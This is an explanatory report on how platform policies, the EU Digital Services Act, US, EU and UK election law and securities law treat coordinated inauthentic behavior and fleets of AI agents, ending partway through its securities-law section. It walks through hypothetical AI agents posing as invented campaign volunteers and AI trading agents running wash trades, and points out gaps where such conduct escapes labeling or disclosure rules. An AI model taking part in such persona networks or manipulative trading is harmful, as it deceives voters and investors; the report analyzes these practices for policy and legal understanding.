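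TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to the state's attorney general, describes technology for finding bots, spam and fake likes by examining how people operate accounts. *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 14 million fake accounts in the US in one quarter and blocked nearly 65 million spam accounts. In July, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company would also test detection of accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, finance and medicine.

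### What each platform asks for

| | X | Reddit | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Automated" on the bot's profile | "App" or "Developer Platform App" | On realistic AI media and promotional posts, not on bots as such |
| Named operator | In the bio, with a link to a human-managed account | Developers register with Reddit | None stated for bots |
| Proof of a human | A puzzle or phone number after suspicious activity | Passkey or other check for suspicious accounts | None stated |
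| Limit on numbers | Ten accounts per user, each with its own purpose | None in the March 2026 scheme | No operating accounts in bulk by automation |

Of the three platforms, only X has conditions that help the public recognize automated accounts run by the same operator. If the operator follows them, each bot's bio will name the same company. Reddit's registration gives Reddit a way to contact the developer, but the [App] label only identifies an account as software, so users can't tell from it whether several apps recommending the same product have the same owner.

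## What does the EU's Digital Services Act say about coordinated manipulation?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on how online services handle what their users post. It neither defines coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) nor prohibits users from engaging in it. Article 3 of the adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, defines 24 terms, including "illegal content" and "recommender system", but not "bot", "fake account" or "inauthentic".

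Under the Digital Services Act, content is illegal only if another EU or national law makes it so, and a fake voter's praise for a candidate is usually lawful. A consultant who runs accounts for fifty invented voters therefore doesn't break the Act, though the consultant may break the platform's terms or another law. The Act deals with lawful manipulation mainly through duties on the largest platforms.

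### What the largest platforms must assess

These duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X all qualify. At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks, Article 34 requires them to assess four groups of systemic risk:

- the spread of illegal content
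- harm to fundamental rights, including free expression and consumer protection
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm to public health, minors and people's well-being, and gender-based violence

Article 34(2) also requires platforms to analyze how "intentional manipulation" affects these risks, including manipulation through "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service". Article 35 requires platforms to reduce the risks with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures.

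The Act's recitals, introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but create no duties of their own, address coordinated manipulation. Recital 84 lists fake accounts and bots as examples of "inauthentic use" and describes manipulation as "oftentimes" coordinated. Recital 104, on codes of conduct, warns of "coordinated operations aimed at amplifying information, including disinformation", again citing bots and fake accounts as examples.

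Manipulation under the Act often involves coordination but does not require it, and the accounts need not be under common control. A single fake account with a huge audience could qualify, as could a thousand accounts with separate owners.

Recital 84's reference to bots concerns those that rapidly spread content that is illegal or breaks the platform's terms, and that contributes to disinformation campaigns. An automated account that posts the weather does not do this, and neither does a retailer's fleet of customer service agents.

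Article 34(2) may cover a fleet of agents even if they are truthfully labeled, because it lists "automated exploitation" as an alternative to "inauthentic use". If an operator uses a hundred labeled agents to push a topic up the feed, the platform may have to treat this as manipulation, even though Meta's CIB policy would not cover it. Agents that start amplifying one another without anyone intending it are a harder case because they don't fit "intentional manipulation". But Article 34(1) covers risks from any use of the service, so a platform should probably still assess them.

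The platforms' own definitions also matter, because a risk assessment must consider a platform's terms and how it enforces them. Meta was free to delete its rule against faking popularity, but the deletion did not reduce the risks Meta must assess. Article 35 lists changes to a platform's terms among the possible remedies, so a regulator could argue that Meta's narrower policy leaves a risk unaddressed.

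### From risk assessment to fine

The Act relies on platforms to examine themselves, under the supervision of auditors and the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The process has six steps:

1. The platform assesses its risks and keeps the supporting documents for at least three years.
2. It chooses its own measures. Article 35 suggests some, such as changing the terms, strengthening moderation and adjusting the recommender system, which decides what users see.
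3. An independent auditor, paid by the platform, checks compliance at least once a year. If the audit opinion is anything less than "positive", the platform has a month to set out how it will follow the recommendations or to justify not doing so.
4. The platform publishes the assessment, the measures and the audit within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential or security-sensitive passages, but regulators receive the full versions.
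5. If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings. It can then demand documents, inspect offices and order access to algorithms.
6. The Commission sends the platform preliminary findings and considers its reply. It may then close the case, accept binding commitments or adopt a non-compliance decision, with a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €3 billion. The Commission can impose it for negligent as well as intentional breaches, so it doesn't have to prove that a platform wanted the manipulation to succeed.

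The operator of a fake network does not pay this fine, but the Commission can demand information from other businesses likely to know about a suspected breach. A marketing agency that ran a fleet of AI agents on the platform could receive such a demand, and it could be fined up to 1 percent of its own turnover for giving misleading answers.

The main weakness of the process is that it starts with the platform's own search for fake networks. A platform that searches less thoroughly will find fewer of them, so it can report a smaller problem and will have less to explain. Auditors can test the platform's methods, but they work largely from its data. The Act also doesn't specify how many fake accounts make a risk systemic.

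### The Code of Conduct and the election guidelines

The Code of Conduct on Disinformation describes manipulation in more detail than the Act does. It began as a voluntary code of practice, which its signatories strengthened in 2022. In February 2025, the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, recognized it as a code of conduct under the Act, effective July 2025. Auditors now check whether very large platforms that signed it keep their commitments.

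Signatories agree to maintain policies against a shared list of manipulative practices:

- fake accounts, account takeovers and amplification by bots
- hack-and-leak operations
- impersonation
- malicious deepfakes
- buying fake engagement
- undisclosed paid messages or promotion by influencers
- accounts that take part in CIB
- conduct that artificially amplifies the reach of disinformation or the public support it seems to have

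The Code mentions CIB but doesn't settle what it means, so Meta can keep a definition based on common control while TikTok keeps one based on public debate. The last item covers false popularity only where the amplified message is disinformation, so it doesn't apply if a company's agents endorse an accurate claim about its product. The ban on buying engagement may not apply either, because the company bought nothing.

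Joining the Code is voluntary, and X left it in 2023. Leaving can still count against a platform. Under recital 104, if a platform refuses without a proper explanation when the Commission invites it to take part in a code, the Commission may consider this when deciding whether the platform broke the Act. Signing a code doesn't prove that a platform complies with the Act.

The Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend that the largest platforms set up a dedicated team before an election, with knowledge of the country and its language, and plan how to respond to incidents. Platforms should detect and disrupt manipulation by inauthentic accounts and botnets, whether or not the operators use generative AI. They should also adjust their recommender systems to limit the spread of deceptive content, label deepfakes and political advertising (which has its own EU rules), and review their performance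 after the election. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission expects a platform that takes a different approach to show that its approach works equally well.

### Enforcement against TikTok, X and Meta

The European Commission's case against TikTok, the one that most directly concerns coordinated manipulation, is still open. On November 24, 2024, the independent candidate Călin Georgescu won the first round of Romania's presidential election after a campaign in which TikTok played a large part. Romania's constitutional court annulled the result on December 6, based partly on intelligence findings about Russian influence operations. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on December 17.

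According to the European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), the case concerns TikTok's policies on political advertising and paid political content, as well as its recommender system and risks from "coordinated inauthentic manipulation or automated exploitation of the service". The Commission is also examining whether TikTok took enough account of the regional and linguistic features of national elections.

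The Commission has to show that TikTok failed to assess the risk properly or to take adequate measures against it, not that bots changed the election result. Even a large bot network would not establish a breach if TikTok's precautions were reasonable. TikTok has reported removing six covert influence networks aimed at Romanian audiences in 2024, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). The removals show that TikTok was enforcing its rules, but not how much manipulation it missed.

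The Commission's case against TikTok over the Romanian election has moved slowly. DailyBusiness.ro reported on October 8, 2026, that the Commission was still seeking large amounts of information from TikTok. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said other European elections could provide further evidence. The Act sets no deadline for such cases, and the Commission appears to have announced no findings on the Romanian election by early December 2026. Its preliminary findings against TikTok in November concerned the "rabbit hole" effect of the app's main feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

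*TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024), an analysis for the DSA Observatory research project, describes two speeds of enforcement in the case. One was the slow work of analyzing systemic risks and setting standards, and the other was a "politically charged scramble" to respond to a crisis. The Commission opened the case quickly, but nearly two years later it was still gathering evidence.

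X's case is easy to misread, because the Commission has fined the company but not for failing to stop manipulation. When it opened proceedings in December 2023, the Commission included X's measures against information manipulation, such as Community Notes, the system through which users add context to posts. The €120 million fine it imposed in December 2025 rested on three other grounds:

- X sold "verified" checkmarks without meaningfully checking who was behind the accounts, which deceived users.
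- X's public archive of advertisements lacked necessary information.
- X obstructed researchers' access to public data.

The checkmark breach is closely related to inauthenticity because an operator could buy a checkmark to make an invented persona look more credible. The Act doesn't require X to verify its users, but X may not present them as verified when it hasn't checked them. The Act penalizes X for the misleading design and leaves the persona to X's own rules.

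Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the EU accepted X's proposed remedies for the breaches. The fine is still in dispute, and Noovo Info's *L'Europe est «prête à défendre» son amende contre X, contestée par Washington* (2026) reported in September that the EU was ready to defend it against US objections. Neither development settles whether X does enough against manipulation, and the Commission appears to have made no public finding on that question by early December 2026.

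The Commission has gone further with Meta, though over scams rather than politics. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on December 3, concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Among other failings, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not introduced or adapted measures to detect fake accounts created to post large numbers of these ads, often automatically. The risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments.

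These findings are preliminary, and Meta can now reply, but they suggest how the Commission might treat automated manipulation more generally. The Commission criticized Meta for repeatedly identifying a risk without adapting to it, and proposed that Meta find out who is behind advertisements, for instance by verifying advertisers. Similar checks on fleets of agents would let a platform establish common control, though the public might still not know who the operator was.

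When the Commission opened the Meta case in April 2024, it also suspected that Meta was not doing enough against disinformation campaigns and coordinated inauthentic behavior. The December findings don't cover that suspicion.

### Foreign information manipulation and interference

The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service, uses a different concept, foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). FIMI is a pattern of manipulative, intentional and coordinated behavior that threatens, or could harm, political processes and values. States, non-state groups or their proxies may carry it out. The service describes FIMI as "mostly non-illegal", so behavior can qualify without breaking any law.

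Because FIMI is a pattern, analysts don't have to prove that a particular post is false. They record who acted, which techniques they used, and how those techniques and channels recur across incidents. Unlike Meta's definition, FIMI doesn't depend on false identities, so an openly state-run broadcaster and a set of anonymous websites could be part of the same operation. FIMI is also narrower than the Act because it requires foreign involvement, while the Act's risk duties apply equally to domestic manipulation.

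The concept helps governments share evidence, attribute campaigns and choose a diplomatic response, including sanctions. It doesn't create a separate duty for platforms, but they can use the evidence in their risk assessments, and the 2024 guidelines encourage them to work with authorities and outside experts on foreign manipulation. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026), for example, covered Russian interference aimed at Spain's election of November 29.

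A foreign hotel chain's customer service agents, however many there are, do not count as foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) because they don't threaten political processes. Other cases are harder to classify because FIMI must be intentional. If a foreign company tells its agents to attract attention and they begin spreading divisive political stories, the pattern may look like FIMI although nobody planned an influence campaign. Analysts who see only the posts would find it hard to tell the difference.

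### What a wrongly removed business can do

The Act gives users rights against mistaken enforcement, and it defines users to include companies. These rights belong to an AI agent's operator, so a business whose agents lose their accounts can appeal in its own name.

Under Article 17, a platform that restricts content or suspends an account for breaking its terms must explain the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated tools, and how to appeal. The duty also applies when a platform makes posts less visible. Article 17 exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", and recital 55 links this exception to the use of bots and fake accounts.

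The exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content can leave an honest business without an explanation when a platform restricts its posts. If a hotel chain runs 200 agents, their posts are commercial, automated and numerous, so whether the platform owes the chain an explanation depends on whether the posts are deceptive. The platform makes that judgment first. If it mistakes the agents' posts for spam, it may give no reasons, and the chain may not know which mistake to contest. Outsiders also lose information, because the Commission's public database of moderation decisions is built from platforms' statements of reasons.

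Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform about a moderation decision, free of charge. The platform must reverse the decision if the complaint shows it was wrong, and it may not decide complaints by automated means alone. In 2026, some X users said their appeals had been rejected instantly. Those in the EU could ask whether qualified staff had supervised the decisions, as the Act requires.

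The right to complain has no exception for high-volume commercial content, so a business that received no explanation can still complain. It is less clear when its six-month period for complaining begins, since the period normally runs from the day the platform informs the user. It is also unclear how far these rights extend, because they cover action against "information" that users provide. A false profile is plainly information, but a platform might argue that suspending a company for having too many accounts concerns the company's conduct and lies outside the rules.

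A business can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Users pay little or nothing, and if they win, the platform pays the body's fees and reimburses their reasonable expenses. But the decision doesn't bind the platform, and 90 days is a long time for a company whose customer service has disappeared. The business can go to court at any stage, which is slower and more expensive in many countries but can produce a binding order.

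The complaint and dispute procedures don't apply to most small platforms. A business banned by one of them would still generally be entitled to reasons for the ban, subject to the same exception.

### Do vague duties encourage platforms to remove lawful speech?

Critics argue that a duty to reduce "negative effects on civic discourse" is too vague to follow safely. A platform can't know in advance which measures will satisfy the Commission, and a large fine for doing too little would usually cost it much more than removing a doubtful account. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee argued in 2025 that the Act therefore pressures platforms to censor lawful political speech, including speech by Americans.

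Defenders reply that the Act regulates platforms' systems rather than individual posts. Article 35 calls for changes to systems such as ranking, moderation and advertising, and it doesn't authorize the Commission to order the removal of a lawful post. Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor what users post. The Act also counts damage to free expression as a systemic risk, so a platform that removes too much could breach the Act. Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, made a related point about the TikTok case, saying the Commission was not trying to decide who should win elections.

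The legal scholar Martin Husovec argued in 2024 that the Act allows the Commission to require content-neutral changes to how a service works, but not to use the risk rules to create new bans on lawful content.

The reply is convincing for fake accounts, because a platform can detect shared devices or automated logins without judging anyone's opinions. It is less convincing for disinformation. Under Recital 84, platforms should pay particular attention to misleading content that is not illegal, and a recommender system must identify such content before it can show less of it. Demotion also leaves a post online but removes most of its audience, so regulating the system can still affect what people can say to one another.

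The penalties platforms face also lend some support to the critics' argument. The Commission can in principle fine a platform for suppressing lawful speech, but a missed influence operation before an election attracts far more attention than a few hundred mistaken suspensions. Businesses with many automated accounts are especially vulnerable, because platforms do not have to give reasons for the kind of removal most likely to affect them.

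## What do election laws count as coordination and as hidden influence?

In US campaign finance law, coordination is cooperation between a candidate and an outsider who spends money on the election. If a wealthy supporter plans a television ad with the candidate's staff and then pays for it, the law treats the cost as a gift to the campaign. The cost counts toward the limit on what one donor may give a candidate, which was $2,700 in the 2016 election cycle, and the campaign must report it. Without this rule, a donor who had reached the limit could pay the campaign's bills instead.

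Platforms use "coordination" to describe accounts that act together, which differs from its meaning in campaign finance law. A supporter who buys one ad at a candidate's request, under their own name, is coordinating in the campaign finance sense. A group that runs a thousand accounts under invented names, with no contact with any candidate, is not, although Meta would probably call the accounts coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB).

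### The payment, content and conduct tests

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces these laws. Its rule on coordinated ads is section 109.21 of its regulations, *What is a “coordinated communication”?* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal rules. An ad is coordinated only if it passes three tests:

1. **Payment.** Someone other than the candidate or party it is coordinated with pays at least part of the cost.
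2. **Content.** The ad is of a listed kind. It may urge people to vote for or against a candidate, republish the campaign's own material, or name a House or Senate candidate in their own district or state within 90 days of the election. For presidential candidates the period starts 120 days before the primary and runs to the general election.
3. **Conduct.** The candidate's side had a hand in the ad. It may have requested the ad, helped decide its audience or timing, or discussed the campaign's plans with the person paying.

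The two sides don't need a formal agreement, and the rule does not depend on deception.

The conduct test also covers shared vendors. An outside group's ads can count as coordinated even if the group and the candidate never speak. This can happen when both hire the same consultant within 120 days and the consultant uses what it learned about the candidate's plans to make the group's ads. A vendor that runs AI agents for both clients could cause this by accident if its system uses one client's strategy in work for the other. The rule protects vendors that set up a written firewall between the teams serving each client, but it describes a barrier between employees and consultants. A vendor would have to work out the equivalent for agents with a shared memory.

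On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on how much political parties may spend in coordination with their candidates, as the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains. A party could therefore pay for all of a candidate's AI agents without reaching a cap. Other donors still face the ordinary contribution limits.

### Unpaid posts by agents

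Most online activity fails the content test. Every listed kind of content, except certain broadcast, cable and satellite ads, must be a "public communication". According to the eCFR's *Public communication*, an internet post qualifies only if someone pays to place or promote it on another person's website, app or ad platform. An unpaid post on X or Facebook is therefore not a coordinated communication, even if the candidate dictated it.

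The exemption dates from 2006, after a court ruled that the FEC could not leave the whole internet out of its definition. The FEC's *Internet Communications* (2006) extended the definition only to paid ads on other people's sites. Under a companion rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), someone who campaigns online without pay is not making a contribution, even if they work with the candidate.

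The exemption made sense when posting took a person's time. A campaign that wanted thousands of posts a day needed either many real supporters or people paid to post, and the FEC regulated those payments. AI agents can produce the same volume for the price of software.

The main legal test of the exemption involved Correct the Record, a political action committee (PAC), which is a group that raises and spends money to influence elections. It supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and said openly that it worked with her campaign. It planned to spend more than $1 million on a team that would confront Clinton's critics online, and it also commissioned a poll, booked media guests and ran a fact-checking operation. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained that the PAC had spent up to $5.95 million on the campaign's behalf without reporting it as a contribution. Correct the Record argued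 that its spending went into free internet posts. With only four of its six seats filled, the FEC split two to two, and the complaint failed.

In July 2024, a federal appeals court found the dismissal unlawful. Judge Pillard (2024), in *Campaign Legal Center and Catherine Hinckley Kelley v. Federal Election Commission*, wrote that the exemption could not cover spending only "tangentially related" to a post, such as the cost of a poll whose results later appeared on a blog. The exemption for the free posts themselves was not in dispute, and the court left the FEC to decide which production costs it covers. The FEC then dismissed the complaint again. According to a later note in the FEC's (2024) account of the case, a district court accepted the second dismissal in January 2025, and the plaintiffs appealed the following month.

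The cost of a fleet of agents could fall on either side of this line. Suppose a PAC pays for agents that post free messages on a candidate's instructions. Fees for software that drafts the posts resemble the cost of producing an online video, which even the Campaign Legal Center accepted as exempt. Fees for software that studies voters look more like the cost of the poll. A closer comparison comes from the FEC's explanation of the 2006 rule, which treated giving employees software and internet access to influence a federal election as a contribution. It is an open question whether agents count as employees for this purpose.

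If the campaign runs the agents itself, election law doesn't treat this as coordination, because no outsider is paying. The campaign must report what it spends, but voters can't tell from a payment to a software company which accounts the software ran.

### Rules against hidden sources

Federal law has several other rules on hidden sources, and each covers a particular kind of concealment.

Under the eCFR's *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*, a political committee's paid internet ads must carry a disclaimer saying who paid for them and whether a candidate authorized them. Anyone else's paid ads need the same disclaimer if they expressly urge a vote for or against a candidate or ask for contributions. Readers must be able to see the disclaimer without clicking. If it would fill more than a quarter of a small ad, the advertiser can use a shorter notice that names the payer and puts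 the full version one click away.

Committees must also put disclaimers on their public websites and "internet applications", so a chatbot on a campaign's own site should have one. It is less clear whether an account on someone else's platform counts. Emails need a disclaimer when a committee sends more than 500 "substantially similar" messages. Agents that write a different email to every voter might never reach that number, however many they send.

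A disclaimer shows who paid for a message but not whether a person wrote it. Javaid (2026) reported in *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* that campaigns were already using bots taught to sound like the candidate to hold text conversations with voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), campaigns used AI texting mainly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them.

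Federal law forbids making political contributions in another person's name. An operator who donates in the names of invented supporters breaks this rule, but one who only posts as them does not, because a post is not a contribution.

**Foreign money.** Foreign nationals may not contribute to US campaigns or spend money to elect or defeat a candidate. Ellen Weintraub, then the FEC's chair, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that accepting "anything of value" from a foreign national in connection with an election is illegal. For a fleet of AI agents, the operator's nationality determines whether these bans apply. However, in *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court read the spending ban as covering only messages that expressly support or oppose a candidate. Foreign-run AI agents that inflame an argument about immigration without mentioning a vote could fall outside it.

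In 2018, prosecutors charged 13 Russians and three companies over the Russian operation of 2016, accusing them of conspiring to defraud the United States by obstructing the agencies that enforce election and foreign-agent laws. The defendants in Russia never stood trial. Enforcement abroad remains hard. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) described videos that used real people's names and photographs to smear two Democratic Senate candidates days before the midterm elections.

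Rules against fraudulent misrepresentation bar a candidate, or a candidate's agent in the ordinary legal sense, from falsely claiming to speak for another candidate or party in a way that damages them. They also bar anyone from falsely claiming to represent a candidate or party in order to raise money.

The consumer group Public Citizen asked the FEC in 2023 to write rules on AI under this provision. In September 2024, the agency voted not to and issued an interpretive rule instead. The FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024) explains that the law is "technology neutral", so it applies whether the fraud uses AI, a forged signature or any other means. The rule doesn't bind the FEC or the public and adds no duty to disclose AI use.

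The misrepresentation rule protects candidates and parties, but not voters. It covers a rival's AI agents that pose as a candidate's press office, but usually not those that pose as disappointed former supporters, since an ordinary voter is not a candidate, a party or an agent of either. The rule also doesn't restrict most people who aren't candidates. In January 2024, the consultant Steve Kramer arranged robocalls in which a cloned voice of Joe Biden discouraged people in New Hampshire from voting in the primary. Kramer had worked for a rival of Biden's but said the calls were not that campaign's idea. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under its rules on false caller ID, which are not part of election law.

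Even clear violations have gone unpunished lately. The FEC needs four votes to open an investigation, and CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reported in October that the commission had only two members. *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, a press release from the political reform group Issue One, put the backlog at more than 300 enforcement matters. Greenwood's *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (2026) reported that the Senate was due to vote on December 7 on two nominees who would restore the quorum.

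### The EU's rules on political advertising

The EU's Regulation 2024/900, which has applied since October 10, 2025, defines political advertising far more broadly than US law does. A message qualifies if it comes from a political actor, such as a party or candidate, unless it is purely private or commercial. A message from anyone else qualifies if it is both likely and designed to influence an election, a referendum or a legislative process. The message is normally paid for, but the definition also covers "in-house activities", meaning work that a campaign does itself.

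The sponsor is the person or organization at whose request, or on whose behalf, someone prepares or spreads the ad. A candidate whose AI agents post ads without a human approving the text is still the sponsor, because the agents post on the candidate's behalf.

Most duties fall on companies that provide advertising services, from preparing an ad to publishing it. Publishers must label each political ad, name the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, and link to a notice with details such as the amount paid. Sponsors must tell these companies that an ad is political. In the three months before an EU or national vote, these companies may not serve most sponsors from outside the EU. Fines can reach 6 percent of annual income or turnover.

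The regulation exempts purely ancillary services, which have no direct influence on an ad's content or spread. A company that only hosts a campaign's software should qualify for this exemption, but an agency whose AI agents write and publish posts for a fee should not.

An agent's post is therefore fairly clearly an advertisement if the agent posts for a candidate. The regulation excludes political opinions that people express in a personal capacity, which protects a real volunteer but not an invented one. It is less clear who must label the post. A platform that hosts it for free is not providing an advertising service, and a campaign posting from its own accounts isn't selling a service. On that reading, nobody has to label a campaign's free posts, even though they are advertisements. A regulator might disagree, since the definition expressly includes in-house work.

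The gap matters more because Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU in 2025, citing the regulation. Campaigns that can't buy ads on the largest platforms have more reason to rely on free posts, where the labeling duty is weakest.

### Imprints and foreign interference in the UK

The UK's Elections Act 2022 requires digital campaign material to carry an imprint giving the name and address of its promoter and of anyone on whose behalf the promoter published it. The promoter is the person who causes the material to be published. The duty applies to everyone for paid political ads, but only to candidates, parties, elected officials and registered campaign groups for unpaid posts.

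Unpaid election posts by a candidate's agent must therefore carry the candidate's imprint, either in the post or, if that isn't practical, somewhere directly accessible from it. The law doesn't ban the agent from using an invented persona, but an imprint on every post would largely defeat the persona's purpose. Private citizens and unregistered groups, including a group that runs a thousand agents, can still post without an imprint if they don't pay for promotion.

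The National Security Act 2023 goes much further where a foreign state is involved. Its foreign interference offense applies when someone acts for or on behalf of a foreign power, or to benefit one, and aims to cause an effect such as interfering with how people take part in politics. The conduct must be coercive, criminal in itself or based on a misrepresentation. A misrepresentation can concern a person's identity or purpose, and it can consist of true information presented misleadingly. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison.

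This is the election-related rule closest to Meta's definition of CIB, because a false identity can be enough even when every post is accurate. Unlike CIB, it doesn't require a network, so a single account could qualify. Recklessness is also enough. An operator who knows that agents working for a foreign government may pose as British voters, and takes that risk without good reason, could be guilty even if they didn't want it to happen.

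As introduced in early 2026, the UK government's Representation of the People Bill mainly dealt with matters such as votes at 16, voter registration and tighter checks on political donations. The donor checks could make it harder to fund a fleet of AI-run accounts with hidden foreign money, but they would not show voters that one operator runs the accounts.

### What courts have done with deepfake laws

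More than half of US states have laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of candidates. Court cases over these laws concern individual videos, but they show what legal challenges a state law on AI agents would have to survive.

California passed two such laws in 2024. One barred people from maliciously distributing deceptive media about candidates in the months around an election. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, sued. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025. He found that the law restricted speech based on its content and that the state had less restrictive ways to fight deception, such as answering false speech with more speech. The law allowed labeled parody, but the label had to be as large as the biggest text in the video, which would have filled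 Kohls's screen.

California's other law required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. Mendez held that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what users post. A federal judge in Hawaii struck down that state's deepfake law in early 2026. Minnesota's law survived an early challenge in 2025 on procedural grounds, so the ruling did not establish that the law is constitutional.

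A Texas case is even closer to the fake voter problem. State law made it a crime to misrepresent the source of a campaign message in order to hurt a candidate or sway an election. Texas's highest criminal court struck that law down in *Ex parte Stafford* (2024), so even a ban aimed narrowly at false sources may not survive a court challenge.

Proving joint action can be just as difficult. Douglass Mackey was convicted of conspiring to deprive people of their right to vote after posting images in 2016 that told Clinton supporters they could vote by text message. A federal appeals court reversed the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors hadn't proved that he knowingly joined an agreement with others who had circulated similar images in private groups. Matching posts from separately owned agents would be even weaker evidence of an agreement, unless something else showed that their operators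 had agreed on a plan.

Disclosure rules have fared better in court than bans. The Supreme Court upheld disclaimers on political ads in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), and a law requiring candidates and paid advertisers to identify the AI agents that speak for them would build on that precedent. A ban on invented personas would be closer to the Texas law, and a disclosure duty on unpaid, independent speakers would conflict with the right to speak anonymously. States that put the duty on platforms would also face challenges under Section 230. California's bot law avoids the Section 230 problem by regulating the people who use bots.

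### A campaign with 500 volunteer-styled agents

Suppose a candidate's campaign sets up 500 AI agents on social media. Each has a name, a photo and a hometown, and claims to be a volunteer who knocks on doors for the candidate. The agents praise the candidate, answer critics and like one another's posts. How election law treats them depends on who runs them and whether anyone pays a platform.

| Who runs the agents | US federal law | EU regulation |
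|---|---|---|
| The campaign, with free posts | No disclaimer on the posts; the campaign reports its costs | Political advertising, but possibly nobody has to label it |
| The campaign, paying to promote posts | Disclaimer naming the campaign | Label naming the campaign as sponsor |
| An agency the campaign hires, with free posts | Same as if the campaign ran them | The agency is providing an advertising service and probably has to label the posts |
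| An outside group, on the campaign's instructions, with free posts | The posts are exempt, but some of the costs may be an illegal contribution | Political advertising, with the same doubt about who labels it |
| An independent group, with free posts | Not coordinated; a PAC must still report its spending | Political advertising if designed to influence the vote, with the same doubt |

US law is weakest in the simplest case, where the campaign does everything itself. The agents falsely claim to be volunteers, but they do speak for the campaign, so they aren't misrepresenting whom they represent. If a rival ran the same 500 agents to embarrass the candidate, the rival might break the misrepresentation rule, provided a pretend volunteer counts as the candidate's "agent". The law therefore protects the candidate from fake volunteers more readily than it protects voters.

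EU law would reveal more if an agency is involved, because the agency's label on each post would name the sponsor. UK law would require the candidate's imprint on every version the campaign runs. If posts from 500 supposed volunteers all carry the same name and address, a reader who compares several can work out that the accounts share an operator. Neither the label nor the imprint reveals how many accounts there are, or that the volunteers don't exist.

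The American campaign could follow every federal election rule and still lose all 500 accounts, because Meta could remove them for inauthentic behavior.

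## How does securities law define manipulation by linked or disguised traders?

Securities law deals more directly than election law with one trader posing as many. Investors often treat heavy trading as a sign that many people want a stock, so a trader who fakes that activity can attract real buyers. US and EU rules ban such trading even when every account is in its owner's real name, because the trades themselves mislead people.

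### A wash trade in numbers

Suppose one owner runs two AI trading agents, each with its own brokerage account. Agent A holds 1,000 shares in a small company. The stock last traded at $10.00, and about 5,000 shares normally trade each day. Agent A sells its shares to agent B for $10.00 each. B sells them back at $10.01, A sells them again at $10.02, and so on until the agents have made 20 trades, the last at $10.19.

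| | What the market sees | What changed for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 20,000 extra shares traded, four times a normal day | Still holds 1,000 shares |
| Price | Up from $10.00 to $10.19 | Agent A has lost $100 and agent B has gained $100 |
| Money | $201,900 of trading | Has paid only trading fees |
| Participants | 20 purchases and 20 sales, with no names | Was on both sides every time |

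The owner can now sell to people who noticed the activity. If the owner finds buyers for another 10,000 shares at $10.19, the sale brings in $1,900 more than it would have at $10.00.

### Wash sales and matched orders

The main US ban on such trades is section 9(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which Justia's *Manipulation of security prices* reproduces. One of the two practices the section covers is the wash sale, a trade with no change in beneficial ownership. The beneficial owner is whoever really controls or profits from the shares, so the owner in the example could not escape the ban by opening agent B's account in a cousin's name.

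With matched orders, a trader places an order knowing that someone has placed, or will place, an opposite order of about the same size, at about the same time and price. The two sides can have different owners, whereas a wash sale requires common control. If two friends tell their agents to trade the same 1,000 shares back and forth, the shares change hands, but the trades still give a false picture of demand.

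Both bans apply only to someone who acts "for the purpose of creating a false or misleading appearance" of active trading or of the market for the security. An investor whose two agents trade with each other once, without that purpose, doesn't break section 9(a)(1).

### Apparent activity, deception and spoofing

Section 9(a)(2) applies even when the traders buy from or sell to strangers. It forbids anyone, alone or with others, to carry out a series of trades that creates actual or apparent active trading, or moves the price, in order to induce other people to buy or sell. Suppose ten agents with the same owner spend an hour buying a stock on the open market to make demand appear to be surging. Every trade is real and the owner ends up with more shares, but the buying can be illegal because of its purpose.

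Any large purchase can push up a price, so the trader's purpose separates manipulation from ordinary investing. The law firm Rahman Ravelli notes that Congress wanted to protect "the natural law of supply and demand" but that courts have never settled exactly what that means. US appeals courts also disagree on whether real trades made with a manipulative purpose count as manipulation on their own, or whether the trader must deceive the market in some further way.

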